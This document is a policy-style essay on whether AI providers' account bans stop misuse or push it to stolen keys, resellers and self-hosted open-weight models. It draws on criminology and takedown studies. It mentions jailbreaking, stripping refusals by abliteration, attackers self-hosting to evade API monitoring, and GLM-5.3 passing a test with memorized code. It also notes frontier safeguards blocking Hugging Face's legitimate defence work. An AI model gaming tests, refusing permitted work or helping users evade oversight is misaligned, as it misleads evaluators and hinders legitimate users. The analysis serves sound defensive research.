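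The person misusing an exposed machine may not be its owner. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or probing for files that might contain secrets (Markovic 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). One group sent its full instructions for an automated hacking agent, expecting a real model to carry them out.

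Criminals who use a stranger's model in this way stay anonymous and have no account to lose. The machine's owner could read their requests, but many owners don't realise their machine is open. Symantec learned as much as it did only because the criminals happened to choose a decoy.

State-backed spies appear to have installed their own models on other people's computers. In *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published in September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported open-weight models running inside cloud systems that attackers had broken into. Google suspects UNC6508, a group it links to China that has spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. The models ran at the victims' expense and kept the attackers' requests away from the monitoring on commercial APIs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*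 (2026). Some news coverage presented the suspected link to UNC6508 as established.

The victims were then best placed to notice. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, points out that research institutions already use a lot of computing power, so an extra AI model is easy to overlook. In earlier break-ins, UNC6508 also remained on some research networks for more than a year before anyone detected it. Even a victim who notices the extra computing may never learn what the group asked the model, unless the requests are still on the server.

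The records and the power to act therefore lie with different people at each destination:

| Where the user goes | Who receives the requests | What records exist | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival provider | The rival | Requests, replies and account details, but no history from the old provider | The rival, by banning the account |
| Stolen access | The provider, under an innocent customer's name | The provider's logs and the victim's bills | The provider or the victim, by cancelling the key |
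| Reseller | The provider, under the reseller's accounts or stolen ones; sometimes a different company | The provider's logs, which mix up many users; the reseller's customer list | The provider, until the reseller finds new accounts |
| Inference host | The host, but not the model's developer | Whatever the host keeps | The host, though other hosts offer the same model |
| Self-hosting on the user's own computer | Nobody else | Whatever the user keeps | Nobody, without access to the computer |
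| Self-hosting on a rented server | Nobody else | The cloud company's payment and usage records | The cloud company |
| Self-hosting on a hacked server | Nobody else, unless the victim finds the model | The victim's bills and cloud logs | The victim or the cloud company |

### What criminals discuss on forums

None of this shows how many people choose each destination. Criminals' online discussions give some clues. According to Help Net Security, the security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of AI grew by 45% overall. Mentions of AI agents, the protocol that connects them to other software, and a technique for hijacking them rose by 67%.

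Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also climbed sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some members remove the models' refusals themselves. Bitsight sees this as a sign of where skilled criminals are heading. One possible reason, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), is that open-weight models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones.

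But jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, was still the most popular AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. People who have removed a model's refusals have little need to jailbreak it, so the topic's continued popularity suggests that many forum members still use models with their safeguards in place, often on a monitored service.

Over the same months, mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and mentions of phishing by 8.5%. This doesn't mean that ransomware attacks halved. Police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the drop, and some members may have found AI more interesting to discuss. Because mentions can change this much for such reasons, a rise in mentions of open-weight models doesn't establish a similar rise in their use. Mentions of WormGPT and other criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%, almost the same as phishing,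 so the decline in chatbot mentions may have nothing to do with AI.

Sellers on the forums also have a reason to exaggerate. One offers MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool that buyers use by pasting in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys. The seller claimed it had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but the figures came from the seller's own dashboard and Bitsight couldn't verify them. Some buyers may struggle to use what they buy. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found forum members advertising keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, while others asked for help with basic setup.

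Forums may also give a poor picture of the most capable users. Check Point Research considers debates about whether to use commercial, jailbroken or local models typical of less skilled criminals, which seems to conflict with Bitsight's view that the discussions show where skilled criminals are going. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* adds that people who run models on their own machines don't need to buy access or talk to developers on public forums. If more criminals learn to do this, forum discussion of local models could fall even as their use grows.

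## Do bans remove operations or only move them?

A user banned from one AI model can move to another, but may not. Police faced the same problem long before AI companies did. When officers clear drug dealers off a street corner, the dealers may give up or set up on the next corner. Criminologists call it displacement when blocking an offence shifts it to another place, time, method or tool. Sometimes offending also falls in places where the police did nothing, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

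### Evidence from street crime

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers tested the common assumption that crime always moves by reviewing 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The evaluators had checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009) sorts the results by what the offenders changed. The second column below gives a possible equivalent after an AI company bans someone.

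| What changes | Possible equivalent after an AI ban | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Running the same campaign in another country | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Giving up malware for fraud | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Choosing different victims | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Switching to another model, or working by hand | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Waiting until investigators lose interest | 31 | 36% | 16% |
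| All kinds | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Evaluators saw signs of displacement in about a quarter of their checks, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of the crimes moved or that three quarters of the offenders stopped. In the 13 evaluations where Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the effects, they found that when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction from the project.

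The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations on its website had designs too weak to support firm conclusions. Guerette adds that some displacement is undetectable, because offenders move to areas where the evaluators have no data or switch to offences that rarely come to light. Undetectable displacement is a caveat in research on street crime, but it is the normal situation for an AI company once a banned user goes elsewhere.

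Someone who loses a Claude account and switches to another model can commit the same offence against the same victims by a different method. Evaluators checked for a change of method only 49 times, and none of the projects involved AI, so the 22% in the table is a poor forecast of how many banned AI users will switch models.

Guerette says that whether offenders move depends on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether another opportunity is close by. When police in London closed streets and increased patrols in an area known for prostitution, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere. Many of them were not strongly committed to the work and gave it up once it became riskier and took more effort.

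By these criteria, an AI ban should displace people more easily than most street-crime prevention projects do. The agency behind GTG-54002, the network of fake newsrooms, had a paying business to protect, and its staff could have registered with a rival in a few minutes. Running a model yourself takes more skill, and criminals on forums still ask for help with basic setup. A casual fraudster is therefore more likely to open an account elsewhere, or give up, than to self-host.

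Another offender may also take over the work. When police arrest a dealer and someone else starts selling on the same corner, Guerette calls it replacement rather than displacement, because the original offender hasn't moved. Replacement matters for influence campaigns run for hire, because even if a ban put the agency behind GTG-54002 out of business, its customers could pay another one.

Displacement can still reduce harm. Guerette calls it benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original and malign when it does more. A banned user who ends up with a much weaker model may be an example of benign displacement. But when an operation moves from a monitored service to a self-hosted model, investigators lose sight of it, even if it becomes no more harmful. This rarely happens when street crime is displaced.

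### Police raids on DDoS-for-hire sites

The best-measured evidence from online crime concerns booters, websites that rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers have little technical skill. Some use booters to knock opponents out of online games. Researchers can count the attacks by running decoy computers that look like the machines booters exploit.

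In December 2018, police in several countries seized 15 booter domains. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied this and earlier police actions using five years of attack records and the booters' own usage figures. It compared the number of attacks after each action with the number a statistical model predicted from earlier trends and the season. Attacks fell significantly after the seizures but recovered within weeks, and the large booters that survived took over much of the market.

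In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same takedown using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like. They too saw only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned under a new domain.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) has unusually good data on what happened next, because police redirected the seized domains to a page the researchers ran, which let them count the customers who tried to reach the closed sites.

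Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. Most of the new sites had nearly the same names as the old ones, but they attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%, then returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. The police may have caused only part of the drop, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

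In May 2023 the police seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. This time all 11 came back, and Vu and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of attacks. Half of the operators had their site running within two hours of registering a new domain, compared with eight hours in December, although the median time from seizure to return rose from 19 hours to 42. The less committed operators had probably already left the business, so the police were now facing the most persistent ones.

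Someone who monitored only the seized sites and their replacements would have concluded that the December raids had done lasting damage, because most of the visitors had gone. Only the decoys and other attack records showed that the attacks had recovered. Similarly, an AI company that bans an operation can count how many banned users return to its own service, but it can't tell from a low number whether they have stopped or moved to another model.

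Customers of the seized booters had many others to choose from. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. They kept growing at their usual pace, and most of the recovery came from small new booters. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site visited more than one, which suggests that many customers already knew several booters.

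Losing a booter resembles losing an AI account, since the customer can look for a similar supplier. But a seized booter closes to everyone, while a banned AI user can try to sign up again under another name. Booter customers also took less care to hide their identities than many of the operators in AI companies' reports. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a user's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Both differences suggest that a determined AI user would find it easier to continue than a booter customer would. However, AI models differ in quality more than booters do, so a banned AI user may have to settle for a worse one.

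Police can also frighten people, which AI companies can't. After the raids, Vu and colleagues found forum members more worried about arrest than members had been five years earlier, and some booter operators advertised their source code for sale or looked for other work. Earlier, the UK's National Crime Agency had spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for the six months the adverts ran, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Collier and colleagues counted advertising, widespread arrests and takedowns among the measures that worked.

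An AI company can report serious cases to the authorities, but it often doesn't know who the user is. For most users, the worst consequence of a ban is losing an account.

### The attempt to close Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns, often against transgender, disabled or autistic people. In August 2022 a member falsely reported a Canadian trans activist to the police as a murderer, and officers raided her home. She started a campaign to get technology companies to stop serving the forum. Cloudflare, which protected it from DDoS attacks, withdrew 12 days later. Other protection services, a domain provider and several companies that carry internet traffic followed.

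Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured the result using all of the forum's public posts (more than 10 million), Telegram messages, web traffic data and posts on the forum's main rival. The forum was completely unreachable for about a week in September and another in October. During the outages, some members moved to Telegram, and traffic shifted to other domains the forum owned. Its administrator kept finding companies willing to carry it, and the forum was back online by the end of the year.

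Posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. The publicity also attracted newcomers, whose posts became more toxic during their first weeks. Earlier research on social media bans had found a similar pattern. After Reddit banned a pro-Trump group, its members posted less on their new website, but their posts were more extreme. When the site Voat closed, roughly half of its users who followed the QAnon conspiracy theory moved to the same alternative site.

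Halving a forum's activity is a substantial effect, but an AI ban would probably achieve less. A forum depends on its members moving together, so a casual user has little reason to follow it from address to address, whereas a fraudster can switch to another AI model alone. Several companies also acted against Kiwi Farms at once, while an AI ban normally comes from one company.

The split between casual and core users is more likely to carry over to AI bans. If it does, bans will mainly remove people who were only experimenting, and the most committed operators will make up a larger share of those who remain. A company might then ban fewer people and still face harder cases. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson concluded that cutting off a site's service providers one after another is unlikely to be very effective unless someone can stop the people who maintain it, for example by arresting or otherwise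 deterring them.

### What happened to CopyCop

CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, seems to have moved out of an AI company's reach. It now uses self-hosted models but probably began as a customer of OpenAI. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (May 2024), it was "very likely" using OpenAI's models at the time. The network then had 12 sites, which had published more than 19,000 articles by March. Most published a new article every hour, apparently automatically.

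The operators carelessly left their instruction to the AI in more than 90 articles on one site. It asked for a rewrite with a conservative slant against the French government. Other articles contained phrases such as "an AI language model". Recorded Future linked the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who fled to Russia in 2016.

By September 2025, Recorded Future had judged that CopyCop was very likely running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3. Its investigators had found a login page for a self-hosted chatbot on a server linked to Dougan. A French television interview had also shown part of his code, which called Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was paying for the servers. The Post published its findings in October 2024, so the servers were in use within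 months of Recorded Future's first report.

Nobody has documented that a ban by OpenAI forced Dougan to switch to self-hosted models. He may have lost his access, or he may have left because Recorded Future had exposed the network and he expected to lose access. The GRU's money may also have made self-hosting attractive regardless of what OpenAI did. Dougan gave another reason at a round table in Moscow in January 2025, where he complained of Western bias and said "right now there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". But by then he reportedly had his own servers, so the complaint seems to cover the models he was running as well as the ones he had left. He had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles so that he could retrain Western models on them.

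It is also unclear whether the switch made the network's work worse. Articles from 2025 contain messages from the model that its instructions are confusing or that it can't open websites. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can weaken its ability to follow instructions, which would explain why the operators struggled to get text in the format they needed. That is plausible, but the 2024 articles contained embarrassing errors too. Evidently nobody was checking the articles in either year, so we can't use the errors to measure how much quality the operators lost by leaving OpenAI.

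The network still grew. It set up more than 300 sites in 2025, some of them in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages it had not used before. But its reach was smaller than the number of sites suggests. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or received any mention on social media. The rest recycled ordinary news.

CopyCop's greatest successes came from fabricated stories, including fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers, that pro-Russian influencers spread. The AI-written articles mainly made the sites look like working newsrooms. Even an effective ban on text generation would not have stopped the most damaging part of the operation.

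CopyCop therefore shows that a well-funded propaganda network can expand while running its own models, and that losing access to OpenAI would not have ended it, but it doesn't show that bans push people into self-hosting. Guerette's guide describes a similar mistake. After police closed an open-air marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed that it had moved to another site. Investigators found that the other market sold heroin, was much smaller and had none of the same dealers. With CopyCop, investigators are confident that the operators are the same people, but they don't know why they changed models.

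### Operations that come back

OpenAI's reports show more clearly what follows a ban, because some operators return to ChatGPT. OpenAI banned Stop News, an operation that posed as a news outlet covering Africa and Britain, in 2024 and again in 2025. Nimmo and colleagues think a Russian marketing company ran it, because the same accounts also wrote adverts for unlicensed gambling.

In 2024 the operation used ChatGPT to make an unusually large number of images. When it returned, it rarely made images with ChatGPT and concentrated on text, including scripts for short news videos. The videos featured an AI-generated newsreader made with another company's tool. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, also noted that AI-generated images in the operation's output had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. In Guerette's terms, the operation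 changed its method, although it still used OpenAI for much of the work.

The ban didn't end Stop News, but there is little sign that the operation was thriving. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post had received more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, with no evidence that anyone outside the operation was sharing them. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating on the Breakout Scale from the third category to the second, not because of the bans but because other researchers had found that the "partnerships" with British websites behind the higher rating were probably fictitious.

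A network can also continue without returning to the provider. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote posts attacking the president of the Philippines and Hong Kong democracy activists. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found some of the network's accounts on X, which had kept operating after the ban. The operators may have switched to another model, written posts themselves or reused old material. OpenAI couldn't tell which from its own records.

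Some operators plan how to explain a ban to their victims. After WhatsApp closed fake investment groups run by scammers who appeared to be in Cambodia, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

These cases are biased towards failed bans. Companies have no return to report when an operator gives up after a first ban, and they may have none when an operator moves to a model nobody monitors. Stop News shows that bans don't always work, but a list of returning operators can't establish how often bans fail.

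### Banning now or watching longer

A company might do better to leave an operator's account open for a while than to ban it immediately. Its investigators could use the time to find linked accounts, identify the people behind them and learn which other tools they use. A ban ends this work and warns the operator that the company has noticed the misuse. If the operator then moves to a self-hosted model, the company has lost its best source of information and may not have prevented any misuse.

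Police have used this approach against online drug markets. When they closed the market AlphaBay in 2017, many of its users moved to another, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server. The police had in effect chosen where the displaced users would go. Before the booter raids of 2022, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters for a different purpose, to make customers distrust every booter they found. It warned people who registered that they were breaking the law.

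An AI company can't arrange for a banned user to move to a service it controls. It can only delay the ban to learn more, and meanwhile the user may keep using its model to deceive people on fake dating apps or steal another company's data. The company would be letting some people be harmed for the chance of protecting others later, with no court or regulator to approve the decision. Vu and colleagues note that such operations raise questions about entrapment and about harm caused by the operation itself, even when police run them.

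The case for delaying a ban is stronger when the harm is slow and important facts are still missing. Waiting a few more weeks to ban GTG-54002 might have revealed a customer, though it would have allowed some more fake articles that few people would read. Without a date for the ban, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic waited on purpose.

A company could also keep the account open while blocking the most dangerous requests and warning the people being targeted. But operators notice when a model starts refusing requests. Zhipu's employees noticed and switched to other models. Partial blocking may therefore give investigators only a little more time than a ban.

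How long a company waits before banning users should depend on what they would do after a ban. If most would give up, waiting gains little and a prompt ban is better. If most would move to a model that nobody monitors, the company gains more by learning about them first. Companies currently have to make this choice without knowing how common either outcome is.

### How to measure displacement

AI companies could start with figures they already have. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but not how many belonged to people it had banned before or how long those people took to return. Vu and colleagues recorded both for booters. A rising share of repeat offenders among banned accounts would suggest that bans were only interrupting the same people.

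To find users who had moved to a competitor, companies would have to compare records. One could give another a list of phone numbers, payment details and web addresses from the accounts it had banned, scrambled so that only matches were readable. The second company could then count how many turned up among its new customers over the next few months. Careful users would change these details, so the count would miss them. Some people use several AI services anyway, so only an increase in matches after the ban would point to displacement.

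The most important measurement has to come from outside the AI companies, as the decoys did for booters. For propaganda, researchers can count what an operation publishes. Anthropic released a sample of the fake news sites in GTG-54002, so anyone can check whether the sites are still posting and whether the style or language of their articles has changed. If output fell on the day of the ban and stayed low for months, that would be good evidence that the ban had worked. If articles stopped for a week and then resumed with different mistakes, the agency had probably found another model.

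A single operation can stop or restart for unrelated reasons, such as a client's contract ending, so researchers would need the dates of many bans. They would also have to compare the banned operations with similar ones that no company had yet banned. Because companies ban operations on different dates, nobody would have to delay a ban to make this comparison possible. Researchers would also need records from before each ban and would have to allow for seasonal changes, as Vu and colleagues did when they compared the December 2022 raids with the previous Christmas.

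This would work best for influence campaigns and worst for hacking and espionage, where victims may not know they were attacked and investigators can rarely tell from the attack which model helped with it. To find out what banned hackers use next, investigators would have to access the hackers' machines, as Google did when it found exploit_agent on an open server.

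## How much does it matter that the alternatives are weaker?

A banned user who moves to another model often ends up with a worse one. A ban can prevent a lot of harm even when nearly all banned users continue their misuse, provided the new model is much weaker. If it is almost as good, the ban does little more than delay them while they switch.

### A formula for the harm that remains

A simple formula gives the share of harm that remains after a ban:

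p × q × (1 − t)

Here p is the share of banned users who resume elsewhere, q is how effective they are with the substitute compared with before, and t is the share of the period they lose in moving. Suppose 80% of banned users resume, they are 60% as effective, and they lose a tenth of the year. Then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.43, so 43% of the harm remains. If a better substitute raises q to 0.95, 68% remains. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

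| Situation | p | q | t | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker substitute | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Nearly equal substitute | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Task beyond the substitute's abilities | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Determined operator with an equal model ready | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Substitute that refuses less | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 111% |

A ban achieves nothing in the fourth case. It achieves almost nothing against an operation that already switches between several companies' models, because the operation loses one supplier and continues the same day with the others.

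In the last case the ban backfires, which can happen when the old model's refusals hindered the user more than its abilities helped. Something similar happened to the model host Hugging Face during a cyberattack. When it asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used Zhipu's open-weight GLM instead, according to ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. An attacker who met the same refusals would have the same reason to switch.

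The people who give up after a ban are probably the least harmful. If the fifth who quit had caused only 5% of the harm, p should be 0.95 instead of 0.8, and the harm remaining in the first case would be 51% instead of 43%. The result also depends on the period measured, because an operator interrupted for two weeks loses about half of a month's work but only 4% of a year's.

The formula also leaves out the information lost when a banned operator moves elsewhere. The operator may be banned again after moving to another monitored service, but probably not after moving to a self-hosted model.

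### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure it by giving models the same tests and finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the best closed score to 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177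 days behind.

On hacking, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests. That score fell between those of two OpenAI models released in March (157) and April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October and had been four or five months behind when Zhipu released it in August. The best closed models scored 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

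The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares release dates, which gives shorter gaps than counting back from the present. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

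These results don't establish that open-weight models lag further in hacking than in other work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall. Its hacking abilities resembled those of a closed model four months older, and its overall abilities resembled those of one six months older.

Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used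 code memorized during training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this can't account for the whole difference.

The gap could widen again. American export controls are making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and American companies are getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap of 93 days does not yet support that forecast.

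### What does the gap mean for a banned user?

A gap measured in months can't be converted directly into q. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3's overall hacking score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. So q was close to zero for writing such attacks, though it would have been close to one for writing fake news articles.

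The gap can also close quickly. When Anthropic tested the next Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, on ExploitBench, the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has long warned about open-weight models, so it had an interest in the result, but other testers also found a large advance. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

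In November the Israeli security company A Security reported that two open-weight models matched or beat five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at finding flaws planted in specially built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* warns against generalising from this result. The test included no Anthropic models, and it measured only one part of an attack, with four AI agents guiding the search. Epoch AI found that open-weight models struggled with broader office work, even when the tasks were well defined.

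Even a large gap mostly delays banned users. Someone who needed only what their old model could do will get it back once open-weight models catch up. If q starts at 0.6, rises steadily to 1 over six months and stays there, its average over the year is 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, 65% of the harm remains instead of 43%.

### Hardware and refusals

The strongest open-weight models are too large for most people's computers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, for example, comes in versions with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the small version needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The large one needs about 1,200 gigabytes, or 15 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus working memory. According to ITmedia, Kimi K3 is also too big to run locally in practice.

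Someone who wants complete privacy on a cheap computer has to wait longer for a model that matches the frontier than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Renting servers or using an inference host shortens the wait but means giving up some privacy. Hackers who run models on a victim's servers pay nothing for the hardware.

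People who pay for access may save money by switching. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A cheap, weaker model may be good enough for attacks that can fail many times without anyone noticing.

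Removing a model's refusals could lower its quality, though CopyCop's errors are weak evidence of this. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals using abliteration, which changes the weights directly. According to Kumari, the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

Some users have no safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

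Tests of closed models have the opposite problem. When CAISI compared the American models with Kimi K3, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. The public versions have safeguards, so criminals could use those full abilities only if they got past the safeguards. For forbidden work, q is therefore probably higher than test scores imply.

### Do criminals still want the strongest models?

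Criminals' own choices also provide evidence on q. The sellers of Xanthorox, a criminal tool, advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI that preserved its users' privacy and could write malware and ransomware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the sellers had connected freely available software to the APIs of several commercial models, including Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. Its researchers concluded that criminals struggled to develop their own models and relied on established ones instead.

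The sellers had good reason to use a self-hosted model. It would have matched their advertising, and no AI company could have cut it off. They used commercial models instead, either because those were better enough to justify the risk or because they were easier to set up. Google published the finding in February 2026 and based it on activity in late 2025, months before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 existed, so a seller starting now might choose differently.

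People still trade stolen access to closed models, and prices more than doubled in 2026, which is more recent evidence of demand for these models. But buyers may want convenience as well as quality, since a stolen key works immediately and needs no hardware. It can also cost less than renting enough chips to run a large open-weight model.

Some groups have kept using a model that often refused them. Google describes a Chinese group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, do research and build hacking tools. Gemini would not produce the forbidden capabilities, but the group presumably still found its ordinary programming help useful. Other models can give that help too, so losing Gemini would probably have set the group back less than its heavy use suggests.

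However, attackers can now do some advanced work without a closed model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox browsers in the gap between Mozilla publishing a security fix and users receiving it. It did this for six recent releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files on a victim's computer once the victim visited a malicious web page. The exploit_agent system, which ran partly on local models, worked in a similar way against websites.

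Mentions of open-weight models on criminal forums also rose sharply in 2026. Overall, the evidence suggests that many criminals still prefer closed models but could do without them for a growing range of work. That would make q higher than the trade in stolen access implies.

### Propaganda, abuse images, hacking and biology

Mass propaganda doesn't require a very capable model. CopyCop used Llama 3, a model from 2024, mostly to pad out its sites, and a newer one would have added little. Google found in February 2026 that Chinese, Iranian, Russian and Saudi propagandists used Gemini to write, translate and research faster, but had not gained any breakthrough abilities from it. A propagandist who loses a frontier model can therefore switch to an older one and lose almost nothing. So monitoring helps mainly by exposing operations, as with GTG-54002.

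Offenders depend even less on frontier models to generate images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect them. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Nearly two thirds were in the most severe category under British law. These figures include only what analysts found, so they don't measure how much offenders made or which tools they used. But an offender with a working image model on a home computer can keep using it after a chatbot company closes their account. The companies' checks on uploaded images still matter because they can identify offenders and sometimes children.

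The weakness of the alternatives has mattered most for advanced hacking. Because Kimi K3 failed on ExploitBench, in July a hacker who lost access to the strongest closed models had no real replacement among open-weight models for writing advanced attacks. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had removed much of that protection. There was never such protection against simple fraud and phishing, because older models already write convincing emails.

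In biology, lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first matched its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Open-weight models have now had time to reach the 2024 level, so a ban probably can't keep that knowledge from a determined user. AISI also found that models were increasingly able to support people during laboratory work, where a stronger model might still matter. Some critics of restrictions argue that building a biological or nuclear weapon is much harder in practice than attacking software, because it requires materials, equipment and skill.

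The formula's percentages are also misleading for this kind of harm. A ban that leaves 43% of a spam campaign running still prevents more than half of the spam, but if a ban leaves one capable group working on a pathogen, the average reduction across all banned users matters little. The case for banning such users therefore depends less on q and more on the chance to identify them before they leave.

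### What does the model add?

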